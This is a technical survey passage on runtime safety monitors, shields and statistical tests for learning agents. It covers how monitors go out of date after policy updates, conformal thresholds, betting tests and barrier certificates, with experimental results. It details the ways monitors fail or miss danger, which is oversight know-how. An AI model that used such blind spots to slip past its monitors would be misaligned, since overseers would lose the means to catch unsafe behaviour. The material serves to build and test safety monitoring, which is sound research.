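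*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) limits this kind of loss with a constant C, such that the agent visits no set of states more than C times as often as that set appears in the training data. An average error measured on the training data can then grow at most C-fold. In the junction example, C is 3, so the miss rate can't exceed 25.5%. If the new policy enters states that are missing from the data, no finite C exists.

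### Changed numbers behind unchanged behaviour

SMARLA, which groups states by their Q-values, can fail even if the agent behaves as before. Suppose further training adds 0.15 to both Q-values of the earlier example state, raising them from 3.1 and 2.7 to 3.25 and 2.85. With a bucket width of 0.2, the state moves from group (16, 14) to group (17, 15). The agent still prefers the first action by the same amount, but the monitor now looks up a different group, which may have had a different risk in the monitor's training data or never appeared there.

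Such a shift would move most states into different groups. If Q-values are spread evenly within their buckets, a rise of 0.15 has a 0.15/0.2, or 75%, chance of moving each one into the next bucket. The driving agent has five Q-values, and a state stays in its group only if all five stay in their buckets. If the five are independent, about 99.9% of states change groups. Even a rise of 0.02, which is small for an agent that can earn up to 30 points in an episode, would move 41% of them.

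The policy-change bound is zero here because the two policies are identical. This value is correct, since the true risk hasn't changed, but the monitor's estimate of that risk has. Comparing the agent's old and new actions would not reveal the fault.

Subtracting the largest Q-value from every Q-value before grouping might fix this. The example then gives 0 and −0.4 both before and after the shift. But the subtraction also removes the overall level of expected reward, which in the driving task mainly reflects how long the car is likely to keep going.

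Monitors that read a network's internal activations have a similar weakness. If two neurons swapped places along with all their connections, the network would choose the same actions, but a monitor that assigns a fixed weight to each neuron would give a different result. Training rarely produces an exact swap, but it does change what neurons respond to. A monitor that reads only positions and speeds avoids this problem.

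### Shields built on estimated probabilities

A shield's calculation depends on the environment rather than the agent's policy, and designers often have to estimate the environment's probabilities from samples.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using such samples. One shield treats each observed frequency as the true probability. A robust shield instead calculates a confidence interval for each probability and assumes the worst values within the intervals. Suppose an action never leads to a dangerous state in 100 trials. The first shield sets the probability of danger to zero, while the robust shield's 95% interval extends to 3.6%. If the model has 10,000 such probabilities and all their intervals must hold at once with 95% confidence, each interval has to be wider, and this one extends to 12%. After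 10,000 trials without reaching the dangerous state, this wider interval would shrink to an upper limit of 0.13%.

The experiments tested both shields on two versions of each of three tasks, including Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With few or a moderate number of samples, the shield that relied on observed frequencies often missed the required level of safety. The robust shield met it but earned less reward at first. As the samples increased, its reward approached that of a shield with the true probabilities. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide to build a robust shield. Each safety figure comes from only three runs of 15 test episodes each, so the experiments can't confirm small violation rates. Stronger support comes from the proof that the robust shield keeps the total risk within the limit if the intervals contain the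 true probabilities.

The robust shield also avoids the dilemma that Heck and colleagues identified, in which a shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the other road. It requires the agent to divide its remaining risk allowance among the possible next states in advance. For example, an agent with a 50% limit could assign the whole allowance to one of the two roads before the coin toss, leaving none for the other.

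However, the proof assumes that the probabilities never change. Suppose a car slides in 1% of 10,000 trials on a dry road, and then the road freezes and the true probability rises to 20%. After another 1,000 trials on ice, the combined estimate is only 2.7%, and its 95% interval ends at about 3%. The many dry-road trials keep the estimate low and the interval narrow, so the shield underestimates the risk.

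### Inferring new conditions while running

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that infers friction, mass, gravity and similar conditions from the robot's movements. Before use, the researchers train a set of networks so that a weighted sum of their outputs predicts the next state. While the robot runs, the shield repeatedly calculates the weights that best fit the movements it has observed. If the robot moves onto ice, the weights change, which changes the predictions without retraining the networks. The shield also applies a safety margin, which grows when recent predictions have been poor.

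In simulated tasks, the researchers drew five physical settings from a range of 0.3 to 1.7 during training. They then tested the robots with settings from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and with more obstacles. The shield, combined with a training method that discourages risky actions, balanced reward and safety better than six other methods, even though those methods received the true settings as input. The shield also added little computation, increasing the average time to run an episode in one task from 3.94 to 5.05 seconds.

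The settings changed only between episodes, so the tests don't cover a road that freezes halfway through a journey. The shield typically predicts only one or two steps ahead, so it may detect a slippery surface and still react too late for a fast car.

### Blocked actions leave no record

An intervention also changes the data available for later learning. Suppose a monitor recognizes 80 of 100 dangerous approaches and brakes in time, while the other 20 end in collisions. If engineers retrained the monitor on these records without marking the interventions, it would learn to classify the 80 approaches as harmless, because none of them ended in a collision.

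A shield that learns during operation has a similar problem. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* examines shields that start with wide intervals and narrow them as data arrive. Such a shield treats an action the agent has hardly tried like one known to be dangerous. If the agent finds a mediocre route early, it gathers data mainly there. That route then seems safer than the alternatives because its intervals are narrower, and the shield may keep the agent on it. As a result, the more cautious shields didn't always produce safer policies. In these experiments, the agent chose a random action 5% of the time, with the shield's restrictions lifted, to gather data elsewhere.

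The researchers also varied how often they updated the shield. In the aircraft task, the agent must avoid another plane; in the antlion task, an ant must get past a predator; and in the gravity task, the agent must collect rewards near a gravity well without falling in. Each result is an average of 100 runs. "Unsafe" means the share of episodes in which the final policy breaks the safety rule.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft, unsafe | Antlion, unsafe | Antlion, reward | Gravity, unsafe | Gravity, reward |
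|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 9.7% | −10.74 | 0.0% | −2.32 |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 5.27 | 3.9% | 8.27 |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 6.06 | 8.2% | 12.92 |

Frequent updates made the final policy less safe in the first two tasks and safer in the third, where the agent also earned far less reward, so no single schedule suits all three. Each update changes which actions are available, which changes the environment for the agent. In three of the five tasks studied, reward fell after an update and recovered as the agent adapted.

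Keeping old data is another way to protect the record. *FAITH* (2026) describes a safety filter (a type of shield) that learns alongside the agent from a store of past experience. The store keeps earlier violations and near misses, so the filter still has examples of danger after the agent has learned to avoid it.

### A proof that learning can continue behind a fixed shield

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can learn with a safety filter without giving up any reward that a safe policy could earn. The proof requires a perfect filter, which replaces every action after which safety is no longer certain and leaves all other actions alone.

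The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. If the agent proposes action a in state s, the filter carries out φ(s, a), which may be the same action or a safer one. The agent therefore learns in an environment with the transition probabilities

T_φ(s, a, s′) = T(s, φ(s, a), s′)

As long as the filter stays fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges here. The filter never changes a safe policy's actions, so every safe policy earns the same reward with or without it. With the filter, every policy carries out only safe actions, whatever it proposes. The highest reward achievable with the filter therefore equals the highest reward of any safe policy.

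This holds only if the environment doesn't change, the agent starts in a safe state and the same filter remains in place after training. The proof covers the eventual result of learning, not how long it takes. Könighofer and colleagues similarly state that learning algorithms still converge with a shield if its corrections don't change over time. The adaptive shields described above don't meet this condition while they are being updated.

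Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. A car had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and drive fast around a circle inside four walls in the other. Each observation contained more than 40 numbers, too many to calculate a perfect filter, so they trained a network to approximate one. A filter that used this network's safety estimates allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two learning methods without a filter.

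A second version simulated each proposed action followed by a backup manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could reach a safe state, such as a standstill. It had no violations in five training runs on each task. Agents with either filter earned at least as much reward as agents with neither. The second filter stayed the same while the policy developed from untrained to competent, which is direct evidence that a valid shield can keep working through large changes in a policy. But this filter had access to the simulator at every step, and no equally accurate simulator exists for a real road.

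Other agents may be learning too. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to games between two players who each have a perfect filter. If neither player can gain by changing strategy in the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. This result does not hold if the opponent is willing to act unsafely. In a simulated contest between four-legged robots, agents trained and tested with the same learned filter won more often than those trained with eight other methods.

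### What happens when the shield is removed

The agent in Oh and colleagues' proof can propose a crash at every step and still be optimal, because the filter always replaces the proposal. Gadipudi and colleagues trained three simulated robots to cross an area with four obstacles while a filter prevented every collision. When they removed the filter, robots trained with soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, collided in 98.3% of 300 episodes.

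Their first reason is that the filter corrects many different proposals to the same action, so the agent credits unsafe proposals with safe outcomes. If the driving agent proposes "accelerate" behind a lorry and the filter brakes instead, the agent may learn a high Q-value for "accelerate". Their second reason is that the filter keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the robots never learn to escape from one.

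To correct the first problem, the researchers used a method that learns only from the actions the robots carried out. To correct the second, they generated artificial near-collisions and trained the policy to copy the filter's responses. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision after they removed the filter. The last column covers teams of 16 robots that used the policies trained with three robots.

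| Training behind the filter | 3 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning only from executed actions | 8.0% | 100% |
| Soft actor-critic with artificial near-collisions | 0% | 13% |
| Executed actions with artificial near-collisions | 0% | 7% |

The artificial near-collisions made the largest difference, as both methods failed completely in the more crowded setting without them. The larger teams had some collisions even with them, so good results in one setting don't show that an agent can do without its filter in another.

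An agent's reliance on a shield can also make its Q-values unreliable for a warning monitor. An agent trained with a shield may assign a high value to an action that would cause a crash without it. If the shield later fails or engineers switch it off, the Q-values may give no sign of danger.

The Snake experiments of Könighofer and colleagues showed a milder form of reliance on the shield, which penalties for blocked actions only partly reduced. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) suggests applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent experiences some of the consequences of the actions it proposes. This is reasonable in a simulator, or where the shield was overly cautious, but it would be dangerous on a road.

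*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares agents trained with a shield to agents given one only after training. Adding the shield after training can reduce reward more, because the agent may already have learned a strategy that conflicts with the shield.

### Uncertainty that more data does not remove

Kwon and colleagues separate the uncertainty that learning can reduce from the risk that it can't. They show that the average number of violations per step with their shield is at most

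δ + q(1 − δ)

where δ is the probability that a prediction is wrong by more than the safety margin, and q reflects how often the shield fails to find a safe action. More data can make predictions more accurate, which allows a smaller margin and leaves more actions available. But no amount of data provides a safe action for a car that is already too close to brake. The limit is also loose. With δ at 2%, the value used in the experiments, and q at zero, it still allows an average of 20 violations in 1,000 steps.

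The same distinction applies to a warning monitor. If other drivers cut in 10% of the time without any visible sign, even unlimited data would only lead the monitor to the correct estimate of 10%, and it still couldn't predict which drivers will cut in. Other gaps in the monitor's knowledge require a different kind of data. For example, a million episodes with the shield on may contain nothing about the outcomes of the actions it blocked. Data about the current policy also can't determine what the agent will learn later.

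New data may arrive too late to retrain the monitor if the agent changes often. For a driving agent that crashes once in 1,000 episodes, training a monitor like SMARLA would take 222,000 episodes. At 30 seconds per episode, one car would need 77 days of continuous driving to collect them. If the agent's developers updated it every week, it would change again long before the car had collected enough episodes. A fleet of 1,000 cars with the same policy could collect them in under two hours, but would have about 222 real crashes unless the driving took place in a simulator.

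Engineers could measure how much an update harms a monitor by testing the old monitor on both the old and the new policy, then refitting it and testing it on the new policy again. If refitting restores its accuracy, the update changed either the situations the agent meets or the meaning of the monitor's inputs. Replaying the old episodes through the new network would help distinguish these two causes, because the situations stay the same and only the inputs change. If accuracy stays low after refitting, the monitor may need more data or different inputs, or the new policy's violations may be harder to predict. The test episodes would have to continue after each alarm, because an intervention would hide whether the alarm was right.

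## Statistical tests for a monitor that has gone out of date

Retesting a monitor after every policy update takes many new episodes with known outcomes. Statistical tests can show sooner that a monitor no longer fits its agent. They reduce the agent's situation to a single number, called a score, and check whether the scores still behave as they did during calibration or as a safety certificate guaranteed. The size of the state hardly affects these tests, but they can detect only changes that affect the score.

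### Calibration scores and p-values

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold from old scores without assuming that they follow any particular distribution. Suppose a driving monitor predicts where nearby cars will be one step later, and its score for an episode is its largest prediction error. Engineers record N episodes, called the calibration set, and sort their scores from smallest to largest. If α is the error rate they are willing to accept, the threshold is the score in position

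k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 episodes and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If the new episode comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only five of those places are above the threshold, so the new score exceeds it with probability at most 5%.

A p-value expresses the same comparison as a number. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines the conformal p-value as the share of all scores, old and new, that are at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. If two of the 99 old scores are larger than the new one, the p-value is about 3/100, because the new score counts too. A small p-value means the new episode is unusual.

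The argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Separate episodes of an unchanged agent in unchanged traffic satisfy this. Successive steps within one episode usually don't, because one large error often follows another. After a policy update, the new episodes may no longer be exchangeable with the old ones, in which case the proof of the 5% limit no longer applies.

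### A warning system for test pilots

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for test pilots, who fly risky manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain. In the simulation, the pilot applies the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches half the acceleration of gravity, and the monitor has to warn the pilot at least a quarter of a second before that happens.

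At each step, the monitor feeds the last three sets of readings, 18 numbers in all, to a linear model that predicts the readings a quarter of a second ahead. The score is the squared distance from this prediction to the nearest unsafe example minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score means danger.

The calibration scores come from unsafe flights, a quarter of a second before each failure, so the meaning of the p-value is reversed, and a high value means that the present moment resembles the run-up to a failure. The monitor raises an alarm when the p-value is at least α, and should therefore miss at most a fraction α of unsafe flights.

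Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from ten different datasets, each with 50 unsafe flights, and tested it on 500 simulated flights. The share of missed warnings stayed below the chosen limit, and the monitor still recognized safe flights well. It did worse without the prediction step. The only alternative that beat it applied the acceleration limit directly to the predicted readings, which is possible only when engineers can write the safety rule as a simple formula.

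The guarantee covers missed warnings but not false alarms, so a monitor that sounded the alarm constantly would satisfy it. With 50 unsafe flights, α can't go below 1/51, or about 2%, unless the monitor always sounds the alarm. The test flights came from the same simulator as the calibration flights, and the aircraft model had only three state variables. The study therefore confirms that the method works when its assumption holds, but doesn't show what happens when the aircraft or the pilot changes.

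### One false-alarm limit for a whole episode

The flight monitor's repeated verdicts can't increase the number of missed warnings, but they do add false alarms. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) limits the false alarm rate over a whole run of a language-model agent. A second model, called a verifier, scores each of the agent's actions. At every step, the method estimates how much more likely the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one.

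To set the threshold, the researchers take the highest value of this ratio in each successful calibration run. A run raises an alarm only if its highest value exceeds the threshold, so the limit applies to the whole run, however long it is. The researchers need at least 59 successful runs to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, by the same calculation as for test runs without a failure.

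In tests with three agents and six datasets, the method controlled false alarms better and detected more failures than the alternatives. On one dataset, stopping runs early preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. But the threshold applies to the version of the agent that produced the calibration runs, and engineers have to know which of those runs succeeded.

### Adjusting the margin after every error

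Adaptive conformal inference allows the data to change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error rate used to set the margin after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the rate in use at step t, and γ is the step size. The term errₜ is 1 if the true outcome fell outside the predicted range and 0 if it fell inside. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the values in their experiments, an error lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the range. A correct prediction raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine correct predictions cancel one error.

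Over T steps, the share of errors differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

This holds for any sequence of data, including data from an agent that never stops learning. With the values above and α₁ = 0.1, the limit is 181/T, which falls to one percentage point after 18,100 steps, or about 600 driving episodes.

For a single episode of 200 steps, the limit is 0.905, which permits any error rate. If an update suddenly made every prediction wrong, it could take 23 errors in a row for αₜ to fall below zero and the range to become unlimited, and a driving episode has only 30 steps. A larger step size of 0.1 would reduce this to two errors, but a monitor with an unlimited range always treats a collision as possible and sounds the alarm whatever the car does.

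Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, a margin with a fixed error rate failed to cover the swings of one stock, while the adaptive margin covered them. They measured success over two-year windows, which suits a long-run guarantee. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than that of ordinary conformal prediction because it applies only on average over the data stream.

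### A wider margin for a limited shift

Robust conformal prediction does make a promise about the next episode, provided that the distribution shift stays within a known limit. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure the shift by, among other options, the total variation distance d. This is the largest change in the probability of any event. Their method then takes the threshold from a higher position among the N calibration scores, at the fraction

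(1 + 1/N)(1 − α + d)

In one example, an F-16 must stay at least 60 feet above the ground, and a neural network predicts the last five of 105 time steps. The researchers added random noise to a recorded flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in the test data. They allowed for a shift of d = 0.142, so to be right 80% of the time, the monitor used the 94th percentile of the calibration scores instead of the 80th. Over 50 repetitions, each with 2,000 calibration flights and 100 test flights, the monitor reached the required 80% with the 94th percentile but fell short with the 80th.

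Zhao and colleagues estimated the limit d by comparing calibration data with test data, but engineers don't have test data just after an update. The policy-change bound in the previous section can supply a limit without new data. If no state's action probabilities change by more than 0.001, the shift over 30 steps is at most 3 percentage points, so a monitor with a 5% error rate has to use the 98th percentile instead of the 95th. Once d reaches α, as it could with a change of 0.01, the threshold becomes infinite and the guarantee is useless.

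### Recalibrating through repeated updates

Recalibrating a monitor after each policy update always relies on data from the policy that has just been replaced, so the monitor can still be out of date. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies a car that passes a pedestrian. At first the car keeps a wide margin, so the pedestrian hardly reacts and the prediction errors are small. If engineers use these small errors to shrink the margin, the car drives closer, the pedestrian steps aside, and the errors grow.

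The researchers therefore recalibrate and then widen the result by the most that the planned policy change could alter the pedestrian's path:

new margin = q + β × (change in the car's controls)

Here q is the threshold from the latest runs, and β limits how strongly the pedestrian can react. The new controls depend on the new margin, so both have to be found together. When the margin is shrinking, a simpler rule gives

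new margin = (q + κ × old margin) / (1 + κ)

where κ combines the pedestrian's sensitivity to the car with the car's sensitivity to the margin. In a second test, with small drones, the margin started at 8 metres, q was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The next margin was therefore (1.31 + 4.8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres. After five rounds of updates it was about 1 metre.

In the pedestrian test, each round had 1,000 runs, and the target was for the pedestrian's path to stay within the predicted range in 90% of them. The widened margins met this target throughout. With plain recalibration, the share of runs within the range dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only as the margin settled. Two thresholds that the researchers never recalibrated also missed the target.

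This is the only one of these methods designed to keep a per-episode guarantee through a series of updates, but it depends on strong assumptions. Engineers need a safe initial margin and a valid limit on how strongly other agents react. The proof that the margin converges also requires κ to be below 1/3, a condition the drone test didn't meet. The drones used learned policies, but only a safety filter's margin changed between rounds, so the test doesn't cover a neural network that keeps learning. All the methods avoided every collision in that test because the other drones had learned to keep clear. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same approach to controllers with proofs of both safety and stability, again with a computed limit on the shift.

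### Betting that the data have changed

Engineers can test for a shift instead of allowing for one. Prinster and colleagues describe such a test as a bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new p-value. If the new data are exchangeable with the old, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no strategy makes money on average. A bettor who expects small p-values can place bets that multiply the wealth by 1.5 − p each time. If an update led to a p-value of 0.1 in every episode, the wealth would grow by a factor of 1.4 per episode and pass 20 after nine episodes.

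A wealth of 20 is strong evidence because a bettor who starts with 1 in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, the bettor's average wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible in a fair game. Engineers can therefore check after every episode for years without raising the false alarm probability above 5%. Tests with this property are called anytime-valid.

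An ordinary test of this kind also raises alarms about harmless changes. *WATCH* therefore gives more weight to old data that resemble the new inputs, and raises an alarm only if the scores still look wrong. In one example, a model predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The method adjusts if a hospital starts to see more young adults, but signals that the model needs retraining if a new microbe makes children unusually ill. A second test that examines only the inputs helps to distinguish the causes. Similarly, a driving monitor would adjust to more motorway driving but raise an alarm if other drivers began to behave differently.

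### Testing a barrier certificate

A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the expected value of B at the next step is no higher than its present value.

If these conditions hold, an agent in state s has a probability of at most B(s) of ever becoming unsafe. Like the safety value in a latent safety filter, B can be a neural network that maps a large state to one number. But a network trained on samples may violate the third condition in states it wasn't trained on. The condition also depends on the policy and the environment, so a change in either can invalidate the certificate.

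Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test the third condition while the agent runs. Their October 2026 method bets that B will rise. The evidence M starts at 1 in each episode, and at every step

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ × (1 + λₜ(Bₜ₊₁ − Bₜ))

where the monitor chooses the bet λₜ before it observes the next value of B. If the certificate is valid, B doesn't rise on average, so the bets don't gain on average either. The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, and the probability of a false alarm in an episode is at most α.

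Suppose the bet is always 5 and B rises by 0.05 at every step. Each step then multiplies the evidence by 1 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.25. With α = 0.05, the alarm threshold is 20, and the evidence passes it after 14 steps, when it reaches 22.7. But if B starts at 0.4, it reaches 1 after 12 steps, when the evidence is 14.6, so the agent fails before the alarm.

A constant bet of 5 is valid only if B can never fall by more than 0.2 in one step, since a larger fall would make the evidence negative. Cao and colleagues don't assume this and limit the bet to 1/B. Under that limit, a steady rise from 0.4 to 1 multiplies the evidence by at most 2.5, short of the 20 needed to trigger the alarm. A certificate that starts at 0.4 allows up to 40% of such episodes to fail, so one failure is weak evidence against it. A steady rise can trigger the alarm before failure only if B starts below 0.05.

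The evidence can grow further when B falls and rises again. The monitor increases its bet when recent changes have been mostly upwards and stops when they have been mostly downwards, so it avoids many of the losses. The designer can also vary the threshold during an episode. A high early threshold prevents alarms about brief fluctuations, while a low one gives earlier warnings but raises the limit on false alarms.

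### Results on small systems and a simulated robot arm

Cao and colleagues first tested four cases with one or two state variables. They used 1,000 starting states and did 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each. They compared their adaptive bets with a simpler rule that raises an alarm when B reaches 20 times its starting value. The table gives the share of starting states from which more than 5% of runs raised an alarm, with the threshold constant at 20.

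| System | Certificate | Simple rule | Adaptive bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | valid | 0% | 0% |
| Two variables | valid | 0% | 0% |
| Same, with a disturbance from step 100 | invalid | 18.1% | 82.1% |
| Two variables, neural-network policy | invalid | 24.0% | 79.0% |

When the certificates were valid, the alarm rate from any starting state was at most 0.9% with adaptive bets and 4.8% with the simple rule. The adaptive bets also detected invalid certificates from many more starting states than the simple rule did.

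An alarm means that the certificate is probably wrong, but it does not predict failure. With a high early threshold, 47% of runs in the disturbed system raised an alarm, though none became unsafe. In the system with a neural-network policy, 43% of runs became unsafe, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%.

The researchers then tested a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action model. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. A run became unsafe if the arm left its permitted workspace. They introduced six faults. Four rotated the arm's movement commands, and one of these also blocked small movements. The other two pushed the hand with a constant force. The researchers chose a low early threshold, which raised the limit on the false alarm probability from 10% to about 27%.

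| Result in 180 runs with faults | No stop | Stop at the alarm | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the workspace | 83 | 19 | 1 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 10 | 101 |
| Raised an alarm | 137 | 137 | 33 |

The monitor raised no alarms in the 30 runs without a fault. In some runs the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. With a constant threshold, 40 runs left the workspace despite the stop, instead of 19.

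Evaluating B and updating the evidence took 0.43 milliseconds per step, less than 1% of the 50 milliseconds between the arm's decisions. But B received 134 exact numbers from the simulator, including object positions that a real robot would have to estimate from its cameras. The faults changed how the arm carried out commands, while the policy stayed fixed. Cao and colleagues leave safe reinforcement learning to future work.

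### What each method can promise

The methods detect different things, and only some of them tolerate repeated looks at the data or repeated policy updates.

| Method | What it detects | Repeated looks | Repeated policy updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed conformal threshold | Unusual or dangerous-looking scores | False alarms add up unless calibration uses whole episodes | Guarantee lapses after an update |
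| Adaptive conformal inference | Nothing directly; adjusts to recent errors | Designed for them | Long-run average holds, but not each episode |
| Robust conformal prediction | Same as a fixed threshold | Same as a fixed threshold | Holds while the total shift stays within the limit |
| Recalibration with a widened margin | Nothing directly; keeps predictions within a margin | Margin covers a whole episode | Holds if the limit on others' reactions is right |
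| Betting on p-values | Data that no longer match the calibration data | Valid at every look | Can detect a harmful update, then needs new calibration data |
| Betting on a barrier certificate | A certificate that no longer holds | Valid at every step of an episode | Can detect an invalid certificate, then needs a new one |

The barrier test restarts in every episode, so false alarms can still add up across episodes. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing α among the episodes. A total of 5% over 100 episodes leaves 0.05% for each, which raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000. In the constant-bet example, the alarm would then come after 35 steps instead of 14, if the agent were still running.

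### Stopping, recalibrating and retraining

The first response to an alarm is usually to stop. Cao and colleagues' robot arm locks its brakes, but a car on a motorway needs a safer manoeuvre. *RESCUE* (2026) describes other research that instead hands control to a stronger policy or returns the robot to a state already known to be safe. It also compares when monitors raise alarms with how long a robot can still recover, since an alarm after that point cannot prevent the failure.

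Engineers can then recalibrate the monitor, but how much data they need depends heavily on the guarantee. For the 95% confidence in a 5% false alarm rate described above, they need 59 safe episodes, or about half an hour of driving at 30 seconds each. A conformal limit of 5% on missed violations requires at least 19 unsafe episodes. If the agent crashes once in 1,000 episodes, collecting 19 crashes takes about 19,000 episodes, or almost a week of continuous driving by one car. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that guaranteed failure detection would require calibration data from both successful and failed runs.

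Recalibration also can't repair a score that no longer separates safe episodes from unsafe ones, so engineers then have to retrain the monitor, the policy or both. Engineers could set a threshold on random scores that gives a 5% false alarm rate, but it would catch only 5% of violations.

Stopping a run early can leave too little data to correct a fault. Cao and colleagues corrected the arm's commands using three extra runs per fault, each of which ended at the alarm or when the arm left the workspace. For two of the rotation faults in the bowl task, the low early threshold ended these extra runs after 23 to 38 steps, and the corrected policy then succeeded in only 1 of 20 runs. With the constant threshold, the extra runs lasted longer and the corrected policy succeeded in 16 of 20.

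Many of these methods also need to know the actual outcomes, which may arrive late. A monitor that predicts a car's position can check its prediction one step later, but one that predicts a violation within 30 steps may have to wait for all 30. If a language-model agent leaks data, people may not discover the leak for a week. If developers update the agent every night, the policy that leaked the data is seven versions old by then.

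Stopping a run also hides whether the alarm was right. The robot-arm test avoided this problem by repeating the same runs without the stop. At least 54 of the 137 runs with an alarm would have stayed in the workspace. A barrier test needs only the current value of B, so it can raise an alarm without outcome labels. A test of the inputs alone can too, but it can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one until some outcomes are known.
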